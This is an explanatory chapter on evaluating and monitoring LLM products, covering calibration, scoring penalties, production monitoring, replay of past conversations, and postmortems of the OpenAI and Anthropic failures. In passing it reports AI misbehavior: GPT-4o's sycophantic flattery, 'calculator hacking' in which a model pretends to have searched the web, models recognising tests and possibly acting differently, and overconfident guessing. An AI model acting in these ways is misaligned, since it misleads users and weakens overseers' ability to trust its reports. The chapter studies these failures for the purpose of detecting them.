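If a set of labeled cases shows that actions marked 0.95 are right 85% of the time, the shop's code can replace 0.95 with 0.85 before applying the 90% threshold. This is recalibration. Replacing each level separately requires enough labels at every level. Platt scaling needs fewer, because it fits a smooth curve with only two parameters, a and b:

recalibrated confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × score + b))

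In exchange, it assumes that the relationship between score and accuracy is S-shaped. Both methods assume that new cases resemble the labeled ones. As with a judge, the shop has to test the result on cases it didn't use for fitting.

Recalibration can't make a score better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. As long as a is positive, Platt scaling keeps the cases in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 Codex attempt 100 difficult software tasks, then had a second agent, built on the same model, review each solution and estimate the probability that it was correct. The estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of the solutions worked. Platt scaling reduced the ECE from 42 points to 1, but the AUROC was only 0.58. Most of the recalibrated estimates were probably close to 35%,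 and so nearly as uniform as those of an assistant that marks everything 0.90.

### Conformal thresholds

A conformal threshold limits errors without turning scores into probabilities. Suppose the shop wants no more than 2% of all cases to end in a wrong automatic action. It takes n labeled cases and chooses the lowest threshold for which:

(wrong cases at or above the threshold + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 2%

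On the 200 tasks, a threshold of 0.95 gives 16/201, or 8%, and a threshold of 0.99 gives 1/201, or 0.5%. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next case is an error. To stay within the 2% limit, the shop would automate only the cases marked 0.99. With fewer than 49 labeled cases, no threshold could meet that limit.

The method works with any score, even a badly calibrated one, but a score that sorts cases poorly will leave few to automate. It assumes that the labels are right and that new cases come from the same mix as the labeled ones. The limit holds only on average over many possible sets of labeled cases, and it is a percentage of all cases, not just the automated ones. If the shop automates 40% of cases, a 2% limit allows up to 5% of the automatic actions to be wrong.

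### Overconfidence in recent models

Kaddour and colleagues found the same overconfidence in two other models. Agents reviewing Gemini 3 Pro's solutions predicted a 77% success rate when the true rate was 22%, and those reviewing Claude Opus 4.5's predicted 61% when it was 27%. Telling the reviewing agents to look for bugs reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 42 to 30 points for GPT and from 37 to 24 for Claude, but more than doubled the cost. For GPT, this lowered the estimates about equally for good and bad solutions, so recalibration would have reduced the error at lower cost. For Claude and Gemini, the estimates fell further for bad solutions than for good ones, though the difference was not statistically significant.

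All three models also seemed slightly better at judging which tasks would succeed before any work had started than after reading a finished solution, possibly because a plausible solution makes success look more likely. With only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance.

*Blind Spots* (2026) asked newer open-weight models to estimate their chance of success before starting tasks in a computer terminal. On one benchmark, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points and the much smaller Qwen3.5 9B by 38 points. On a harder benchmark, the models lowered their estimates, but by less than their success rates fell, so overconfidence grew by 2 to 3 points. A correction fitted on easy cases may therefore be too small for hard ones.

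The leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, reports RMS calibration error based on models' stated confidence. In early 2025, models answered less than 10% of the questions correctly and had calibration errors above 80 points. By spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 46% correctly with an error of 51 points, about the same error it would have if it stated 97% confidence on every question. GPT-5.4 Pro answered 44% correctly with an error of 38 points.

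A more accurate model isn't always better calibrated. The most accurate model on the leaderboard gets 54.8% right with a calibration error of 39 points, while the second most accurate gets 46.5% right with a calibration error of only 20. These figures probably exaggerate overconfidence on ordinary questions. The organizers accepted only questions that several leading models had failed to answer correctly, which favors questions that seem easier than they are. The shop's customers don't choose their messages that way, so the shop has to measure calibration on its own cases.

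### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring tests encourages overconfident answers. A right answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, and developers who choose models by these scores will tend to choose models that guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

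They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has this expected score:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when the model's chance of being right exceeds the target, so the model should answer only then. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a target of 50% and 9 points at a target of 90%.

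The shop's costs lead to the same penalty. Compared with handing a case to a person for review, a correct automatic refund saves €4 and a wrong one costs an extra €36, nine times as much. The shop can therefore score its suite with 1 point for a right action, 0 for a handover and −9 for a wrong action. Automating everything scores 180 − 9 × 20 = 0, while automating only the cases marked 0.99 scores 80. A plain pass rate that counted every handover as a failure would be higher for the more expensive policy, at 90% for automating everything and 40% for automating only the cases marked 0.99.

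In a follow-up study, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested models on 4,326 short factual questions. When the instructions stated no scoring rule, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got fewer right (16.0%) but far fewer wrong (20.8%), because it declined to answer most questions. When the instructions said that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed too and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

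One simple safeguard is to have a model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagree. In a test with Gemini 3 Pro, this reduced wrong answers from 28% to 9% but also reduced right answers from 71% to 61%. The safeguard therefore looks worse when judged by accuracy alone, but it raises the score from 0.43 to 0.52 if each wrong answer loses one point.

Current models do far better than models from a year ago on tests that penalize errors. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. In November 2025 the best score was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 with 79% of answers right. That implies it got about 12% wrong and declined or partly answered about 9%.

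The penalty of 1 suits a target of 50%. With the shop's penalty of 9, the same answers would score about −29, although the model might answer fewer questions if it knew about the higher penalty. When Claude Fable 5.2 didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer rather than declining more than half the time. That rate was 4% for two Gemini 4 models and 8% for LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model. A low rate can mean that a model declines most of what it doesn't know, so it needs to be read alongside accuracy.

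### Do models act on a stated penalty?

Kalai and colleagues' proposal depends on models changing their behavior when the penalty changes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with penalties from 0.1 to 100 points per error in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* and found that the models hardly changed their behavior. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, but the models kept answering almost everything. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding made no real difference.

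The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5 mini's average score (scaled for the size of the penalty) from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models' scores improved, but none reached zero, the score for never answering. The researchers conclude that models have useful information about their own uncertainty but don't act on it. The negative scores suggest that the stated confidence was also too high.

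Models responded more to penalties in other studies. In Kalai and colleagues' 2026 tests, four leading models abstained more as the stated target rose, but not enough, and without the safeguard all four scored below zero at targets of 75% and 90%. *Efficiency Hallucination* (2026) tested whether models would leave code alone when it was already as fast as possible. With a penalty based on a 90% target, they did so 44% of the time, and they never declined to improve code that could be faster. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that the older GPT-4o abstained more when its confidence was low, even without a stated threshold.

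The tests used different models and kinds of question, which may explain much of the disagreement. It is also unclear how well training can fix the problem. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a single model could perform best at every confidence target if the question states the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports an attempt to train such a model, and describes earlier attempts that failed and earlier arguments that one model can't serve every target.

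For now, the shop should recalibrate the stated confidence and apply the threshold in its own code. It should also report how often the assistant hands over a case, as *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) recommends for benchmarks, along with the assistant's score at several penalties and the calibration of the answers it gives.

Calibration error can't replace these figures. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always stated 0% confidence would have no calibration error if it was always wrong, and the largest possible calibration error if it was always right.

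### Miscalibration that the averages hide

Confidence can be calibrated overall but wrong for particular groups of cases. Suppose the assistant assigns 0.95 confidence to 100 refund decisions and gets 95 right. It could be right on 79 of 80 ordinary returns but only 16 of 20 returned gifts, or 80%. Paying the gift refunds automatically would then cost €8 each, twice as much as a review. The shop should check calibration separately for groups where it expects problems, although small groups give imprecise results. A conformal threshold has the same weakness, because its limit holds only on average across all cases.

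A change after release can also invalidate the correction. Answers given with 0.95 confidence may be right more or less often under a new model, and a wave of gift returns after Christmas changes the mix of cases. The shop may not notice for some time, because it often learns only weeks later whether a refund was right. It should refit the correction for every new release, even if the pass rate hasn't changed.

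Confident errors may be too rare to appear in the test. The assistant was right on all 80 tasks where it stated 0.99 confidence, but by the 3/n rule for trials with no errors, its true error rate at that level could still be almost 4%. That is low enough to automate €40 refunds. For the €1,200 sofa, the shop would need an error rate below one in 300, which would take about 900 comparable cases without an error to establish.

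## Monitoring the product in use

A released product soon handles more cases than any test suite contains. Suppose the returns assistant has 20,000 conversations a month, far more than the shop's staff can read. Monitoring uses these conversations to estimate how often the product fails and to warn the shop when that rate changes.

Companies have little agreed guidance for this work. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. Practitioners described missing standards, logs scattered across systems, and right answers that arrive late or never. One said it was unclear what to do after detecting an anomaly. The report collects these views but doesn't measure how common the problems are.

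### From conversation to alarm

The shop's monitoring could work in six steps:

1. Record the transcript of every conversation, with the versions of the model, prompt, policy pages and parser that produced it.
2. Run cheap checks in code on every conversation, such as whether the JSON matches the schema and whether the refund exceeds the price of the order.
3. Send a sample of conversations, say 2,000 a month, to a judge and a smaller one, say 400, to the policy expert.
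4. Add later outcomes, such as a reversed refund or a second complaint about the same order.
5. Estimate failure rates for each version, correcting the judge's figures for its known errors.
6. Raise an alarm when a rate changes by more than chance would explain.

*LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) gives an example of such a record, which contains the pipeline version, the model, the identifiers of the retrieved documents, the time each step took and the result of the policy checks. To protect privacy, the record stores scrambled ticket numbers and can leave out the customer's text. The shop should also store the version of each policy page, because an identifier alone won't show the page's wording that day.

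Data on later outcomes, such as reversed refunds, is incomplete for recent weeks. If staff usually reverse a wrong refund two to six weeks after paying it, last week's refunds will look almost perfect today. The shop should give each week's refunds the same follow-up time, for example by counting only reversals made within 60 days of payment. Some errors are also less likely to show up in outcomes. A customer who was wrongly refused a refund may complain, but one who received €400 for a €40 kettle has little reason to.

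### Sampling and reweighting

Suppose the shop wants to know how often a conversation ends in a wrong payment, meaning a refund that the customer wasn't owed or one of the wrong amount. The shop can use stratified sampling to find more of these than a simple random sample would contain. Its code flags the riskier conversations, such as those with a failed order lookup or low stated confidence, and the expert then grades 200 randomly chosen conversations from the flagged group and 200 from the rest.

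| Group | Conversations | Graded | Wrong payments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 200 | 22 | 11% |
| Not flagged | 18,000 | 200 | 2 | 1% |

Counting all 400 equally would give 24/400, or 6%. That is too high because flagged conversations make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the traffic. The shop has to weight each group's rate by its share of all conversations:

overall rate = 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.0%

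The standard error is about 0.7 points, almost the same as for a random sample of 400. But a random sample would contain only about eight wrong payments, while this one gives developers 24 to study. If the shop cared only about the overall rate, it could lower the standard error to 0.6 points by grading about 100 flagged and 300 unflagged conversations.

Each unflagged conversation in the sample represents 90 others like it, so one more error in the unflagged sample would raise the estimate by 0.45 points. The expert should double-check the verdicts on these conversations.

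### Setting an alarm

Checks that run on every conversation can detect a change quickly. The shop has 20,000 conversations a month, or about 667 a day. If 1% normally fail the schema check, that is about 7 failures a day, with a standard deviation of √(667 × 0.01 × 0.99), or 2.6. An alarm set at 15 failures, about three standard deviations above the average, would go off by chance about once every nine months. If the failure rate jumped to 5%, the alarm would almost certainly go off the same day. If it rose to 2%, the alarm would go off on about one day in three.

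The shop will get more false alarms as it adds checks. Twenty independent checks like this one would produce about two a month, and staff who investigate too many false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

Wrong payments are much harder to monitor because a person has to grade them. With 400 grades a month, the rate of wrong payments would have to rise from 2% to nearly 6% before a comparison with the previous month reliably showed the change.

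### Finding out what drifted

Several kinds of drift can cause the same rise in wrong payments. Customers may send different messages, someone may edit a policy page, or the provider may change the model that the assistant calls. Live traffic mixes the effects of all three, so the rise alone doesn't show the cause.

The shop can separate them by rerunning its fixed suite every day, once with a stored copy of the policy pages and once with the live pages. The table shows which results could change if the shop hasn't released anything new itself.

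| Source of drift | Suite with stored policy | Suite with live policy | Live traffic | More direct signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' messages | No | No | Yes | The mix of items, topics and languages |
| Policy pages | No | Yes | Yes | The pages' edit history |
| Provider's model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Small daily probes of the model |

When the shop deliberately changes a policy, some of the suite's correct answers change too. If the score falls only when the suite is run with the live pages, the shop should check whether the suite's criteria are out of date before concluding that the assistant is at fault.

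The suite's noise limits what a daily rerun can detect. A single run of the 200 tasks has a standard error of 1.4 points, so the score would have to fall by nearly 6 points from one day to the next for the drop to be reliably distinguishable from noise. Comparing one week's average with another's lowers this threshold to about 2 points.

Anthropic recommends moving tasks that a product already handles well into a regression suite, which runs continuously and should pass nearly every time. For the shop, these would be the 164 tasks that always pass. Their results vary so little that even one failure is worth investigating.

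Changes in customers' messages can raise the failure rate even when the product performs exactly as before. Suppose the assistant makes wrong payments in 1.8% of ordinary conversations and 8% of those about gifts. Gifts make up 3% of conversations in November and 20% in January:

November: 0.97 × 1.8% + 0.03 × 8% = 2.0%

January: 0.80 × 1.8% + 0.20 × 8% = 3.0%

The shop can check whether the change in mix explains the rise by applying January's rate for each group to November's mix. This gives 2.0% again, so the change in mix accounts for the whole increase, although the extra wrong payments still happened.

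Misbehavior rates can vary widely while a single model is deployed. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues for OpenAI, tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT. For the median category, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next, but for the categories that changed most, the difference between models was larger. OpenAI also updated the system prompt during these periods, so changes in users' messages explain only part of the variation.

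### Changes behind a stable model name

A provider can change what it serves while the model's name in the API stays the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes on 189 endpoints, each being one model served by one provider. They sent each endpoint the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and asked for one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers averaged their logarithms over 24 requests and compared each average with the next. They counted a change only when the difference was far outside the endpoint's usual variation.

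The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Seven of the ten providers had at least one, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two replied that they couldn't share details and two didn't reply, so the cause could have been a new model, new processors or new software.

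At GPT-4.1's prices, running this kind of probe hourly would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for a test using 100 benchmark questions. The probe was also better at detecting small, deliberate changes to models. But only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned the probabilities it needs.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting model changes from replies alone. The method searches for short prompts where the two most likely tokens are almost tied, so that the answer varies even at temperature 0. A slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the answers stops appearing. Over 23 days, the researchers found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. One change matched the public changelog of Together AI, a provider that had redirected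 requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

Neither method shows whether a change made the model better or worse at the shop's task. If a probe detects a change, the shop should rerun its full suite that day.

### Replaying past conversations

Recorded conversations can also help predict how a new release will behave. Williams and colleagues tested this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing information that could identify the users. They cut off each conversation after one of the user's messages and had the candidate model write the next reply. They then used a grader model to check the new replies for misbehavior. The rates of misbehavior in these replies served as forecasts, which they compared with the rates in real use after release.

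The replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused trouble in the past, got 7 right. Predicting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, the replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

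The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, so that the users' messages came from the same deployment. Any remaining error had to come from differences between the test setup and the live product. These differences caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

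The shop would face the same problem with its order records. If it replays the kettle complaint with today's record, that record will already show the customer's refund. The replay has to use the record as it stood at the time of the complaint and send any payment to a test database.

Some models can recognize tests and may behave differently when they do, so replay's resemblance to real use is another advantage. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations came from tests. It labeled about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional evaluations.

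A replay can reveal only failures that the old messages trigger. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear among 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for it, as in stratified sampling. They also suspect that recent messages predict better than a longer history. But for a December release, the shop should add messages from the previous January, since November's contain few complaints about gifts.

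### A/B tests, canary releases and shadow runs

An A/B test assigns customers at random to the current release or the candidate and compares the results. Both releases run on the same days, so a wave of gift returns affects them equally. According to Anthropic, such tests measure real outcomes, but they take days or weeks and reveal little about why a result changed.

Suppose the current release makes wrong payments in 2% of conversations and the candidate in 3%. For a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of graded conversations per release is:

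n = 2.80² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)² = 7.84 × (0.0291 + 0.0196) / 0.01² ≈ 3,800

The shop would collect enough conversations for both releases in less than 12 days, but its expert would need 19 months to grade all 7,600 at 400 a month. Counting reversed refunds would avoid the grading, though it would miss wrong payments that nobody reverses. The formula also assumes that conversations are independent, so the shop should assign customers rather than conversations to a release and treat each customer's conversations as a group.

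A canary release gives the new version to a small share of users first, mainly to limit the damage if something is badly wrong. With 5% of traffic, the new version would handle about 33 conversations a day. If a fault caused wrong payments in 30% of them, the shop would see about 10 wrong payments on the first day instead of the usual fewer than one. But the canary would be too slow to detect a rise from 2% to 3%, because it would need nearly four months to handle the required 3,800 conversations.

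In a shadow run, the candidate receives a copy of each live message, but customers never see its replies and the payment system ignores its actions. Both releases process the same messages, which allows a paired comparison. Suppose both make a wrong payment on 1% of messages, only the current release does on another 1%, and only the candidate does on another 2%. The releases' results then differ on 3% of messages, and the required number is:

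n = 7.84 × (0.03 − 0.01²) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300 messages

The expert has to grade only the messages on which the two releases choose a different action or amount. When they choose the same action and amount, their payments are either both right or both wrong, so the message doesn't affect the difference between the releases. If they differ on 5% of messages, the expert has to read only about 120 cases. A shadow run therefore takes far less work than any other way of comparing the two releases' payments. However, it can't show how customers would respond to the candidate, because they see and answer only the current release's replies.

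Developers who check a live test every day and stop as soon as the difference becomes significant get too many false findings. If the releases are equally good and developers test at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points, they have about a 14% chance of finding a significant difference at least once. With ten points, the chance is about 19%.

The shop can avoid this by fixing the sample size and checking the results only at the end, or by using a stricter threshold at each look. Stuart Pocock's 1977 method requires a p-value below about 0.016 at each of five looks. This raises the maximum sample from 3,800 to about 4,700 conversations per release, but the test can stop early if the difference is large.

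### What customers' ratings measure

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings cost the shop almost nothing to collect and may reveal problems that nobody anticipated. But few customers give them, and those who do are not typical. Anthropic notes that feedback tends to concern severe problems and that users rarely explain what went wrong. One participant in NIST's workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

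Suppose 5% of the shop's customers are unhappy, and 10% of those leave a rating, compared with 1% of satisfied customers. Among 10,000 customers, 50 unhappy and 95 satisfied ones leave ratings, so 34% of the ratings are negative. If the shop then makes the rating buttons more prominent and twice as many satisfied customers respond, the negative share falls to 21%, although the service is no better.

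Ratings can also reward the wrong behavior. A customer who asks to return a lamp after 45 days will probably dislike a correct refusal and welcome a refund that the policy doesn't allow. A release that approved more late returns could therefore get better ratings while making more mistakes. Participants in the workshops asked how to monitor sycophancy, a related problem in which a model tends to tell users what they want to hear.

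The shop can reduce this bias by comparing ratings only among customers who received the same correct decision. If customers with correctly refused requests rate the candidate higher, the candidate may be explaining refusals better.

### Late detection, unknown answers and privacy

Monitoring detects a failure only after it has affected a customer. In the A/B test above, a candidate with a 3% error rate would make about 38 more wrong payments than the current release over 3,800 conversations. At €40 each, they would cost about €1,500, which the shop might accept. It would be much less willing to send 38 customers' money to strangers, so the product needs a check that blocks such payments.

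For some conversations, even an expert can't determine the right answer. If a customer falsely claims that a kettle arrived cracked, the message, the order record and the policy all support a refund. The shop could learn more by inspecting a random sample of returned items.

The cases with known answers can also be unrepresentative. The shop's code sends low-confidence cases to people, so most verified answers come from those cases. They are little help in judging the refunds that the assistant pays automatically at a confidence of 0.95 or above. To keep the calibration up to date, the shop also has to send a random share of the automatic refunds for review.

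The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyze data on how those systems perform after release (European Commission, *Article 72*). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products.

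Privacy limits how much of this data anyone can inspect. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They also left out temporary chats, business accounts and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. Their rates may not hold for the excluded conversations. If the shop found wrong payments in 2% of the conversations it could inspect, and the 15% it couldn't inspect had them at twice that rate, the overall rate would be 2.3%.

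Outside researchers have even less access. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence is often available only to the companies that built the models. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated their replay with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations.

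The shop can protect customers' privacy by running its code checks as messages arrive and storing only the results. It could still count failed order lookups and malformed refunds, but if either became more common, developers would have no transcripts to help them find the cause. A compromise is to keep the full text for a short period, restrict who can read it, and store the check results for longer.

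## Three product failures and the checks that missed them

OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of changes that made their products worse. The accounts show how well evaluation methods catch real faults, although outsiders can't verify most of what the companies report.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*), but OpenAI doesn't report how many received such replies.

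The update combined several training changes. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that steer a model's behavior during training. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some experts who talked to the model said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Despite the testers' unease, OpenAI released the update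 because users in the A/B test had responded well.

OpenAI monitored user feedback and internal signals for two days, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. On May 2, a week after the update had finished rolling out, the company published an explanation that it called an early assessment.

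### Anthropic's servers in August and September 2025

Three separate faults lowered the quality of Claude's replies in late summer 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives these details:

| Fault | Began | Models with a confirmed effect | First fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | September 4 |
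| Servers sometimes produced out-of-place text, such as Thai words in an English reply | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | September 2 |
| Servers sometimes dropped the most probable token | August 26 | Haiku 3.5 | September 4 |

The first fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated problems.

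The third fault came from an attempted repair. Anthropic had rewritten the code that picks tokens and removed a workaround from December 2024. That workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in the compiler, the software that translates code for the processors. The compiler fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it could come and go depending on whether engineers had debugging tools on.

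Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks, followed by a canary release. The evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where the problems occurred.

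Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. When complaints jumped on August 29, it didn't immediately connect them with a routine change made that day. Anthropic deployed a fix after the first fault had been active for 30 days. On September 12, 38 days after that fault began, *Model output quality* (2025), an entry in Anthropic's public status log, reported that the company had identified the root causes.

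### Claude Code in March and April 2026

On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks, and Anthropic had decided to accept the loss of quality. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people kept the default, and on April 7 the company reversed the change.

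A second change, on March 26, contained a programming error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once when a user resumed a session that had been idle for over an hour, to make resuming faster. Instead, the code cleared it again on every later turn. The model gradually lost the record of its reasons, and users noticed that it was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. Anthropic believes the error also made people reach their usage limits faster, because the servers had to reprocess text they would normally have stored.

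The change had passed several human and automated code reviews. It had also passed unit tests, which check small pieces of code, end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole program, automated verification, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The error was hard to reproduce because it occurred only in sessions that had been idle and because two unrelated experiments interfered. One, a change in how the program displayed the model's thinking, suppressed the error in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and it fixed the error on April 10, 15 days after releasing it.

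Both changes affected people using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. These changes and the word limit that Anthropic added to the prompt on April 16 affected different users at different times, so the complaints seemed to reflect a broad, inconsistent decline.

### The seven methods against the failures

In the table below, "did catch" and "did miss" are based on the companies' accounts, though matching their checks to the seven methods required some interpretation. "Could have caught" and "could not" are inferences. "Could not" means the method doesn't measure what went wrong. The two Anthropic faults that affected token selection share a column.

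| Method | Sycophancy | Wrong servers | Wrong tokens | Lower effort | Lost reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Could not | Could have caught: one suite run on each type of server | Could have caught: many replies at each batch size | Could have caught: several runs at each setting | Could not |
| Perturbation | Could have caught: the same plan presented as the user's own and as a stranger's | Could not | Could not | Could not | Could have caught: the same session with and without an hour's pause |
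| Ablation | Did miss: separate tests of each change | Could have caught: the suite with the August 29 change reversed | Could have caught: the suite with the new code switched off | Did catch: a comparison of medium and high effort | Could have caught: resumed sessions with clearing switched off |
| Grounding checks | Could not | Could not | Could not | Could not | Could not |
| Schema parsing | Could not | Could not | Could have caught: a check for unexpected alphabets | Could not | Could not |
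| Calibration | Could not | Could not | Could not | Could not | Could not |
| Monitoring in use | Did miss in the A/B test, did catch after release | Did miss at first, did catch through complaints | Did miss at first, did catch through complaints | Did catch through complaints | Did miss at first, did catch through complaints |

More runs of OpenAI's existing evaluations would only have measured the good scores more precisely. One way to test for sycophancy is to have the model assess the same business plan twice, presented once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and check that the verdict stays the same. Ablating the finished update might have shown which combination of changes caused the problem, but only if the suite had included a test like this. The A/B test was a poor substitute because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also used in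 training, so a model that had learned to earn good ratings would tend to do well in it.

For the misrouted requests, the choice of what to compare matters more than the size of the suite. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapt McNemar's test to look only for losses, and could distinguish accuracy drops as small as 0.3% from noise. From their analysis, the number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of detecting a drop d at the 5% level is:

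n = f × (2.49 / d)²

Here f is the share of tasks whose verdict differs between the two versions. Suppose the wrong servers lower the pass rate by 20 points, and that 10% of verdicts change on an ordinary rerun and 30% on the wrong servers (these three figures are invented). If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall pass rate falls by 0.16 points, and detecting that drop takes roughly 250,000 tasks. If 16% are misrouted, it takes about 800. Comparing a run entirely on the wrong servers with one on the right servers takes fewer than 50.

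Comparisons with one trial per task can also be misleading about individual tasks. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) cites a study of model updates in which such comparisons missed 42% of the tasks whose results had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those whose results hadn't.

Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters. These would catch Thai words in an English reply but probably not a dropped token, which can result in text that looks ordinary but is worse.

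A test for the lost reasoning could start a session, move the clock forward by 61 minutes and send three more messages. Code could then check that the third request still contained the reasoning from the first two. A grounding check would not have caught this failure, because the material the model received no longer included the reasoning.

### Why hindsight flatters the methods

Every "could have caught" entry describes a test designed by someone who already knows the fault. Before March 26, an hour's pause was one of many situations that Anthropic's developers might have tested, along with interrupted tool calls, changes of model and lost connections. If a team can think of 1,000 situations and has time to test 50, a random selection has a 5% chance of including the one that would reveal the fault.

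Warnings also look clearer in hindsight. As a hypothetical example, suppose one update in 20 is harmful, and expert testers feel uneasy about 90% of the harmful updates and 30% of the others. Only about 14% of the updates that made them uneasy would be harmful. OpenAI now regrets not giving its testers' concerns more weight, but to judge how useful those concerns are, we would need to know how often testers felt the same about updates that turned out well.

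In a retrospective test, Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on the changes that had caused the lost reasoning. With access to all the relevant code, the reviewer found the error with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6. This test has a similar limitation, because Anthropic doesn't report how many sound changes the reviewer would also have flagged.

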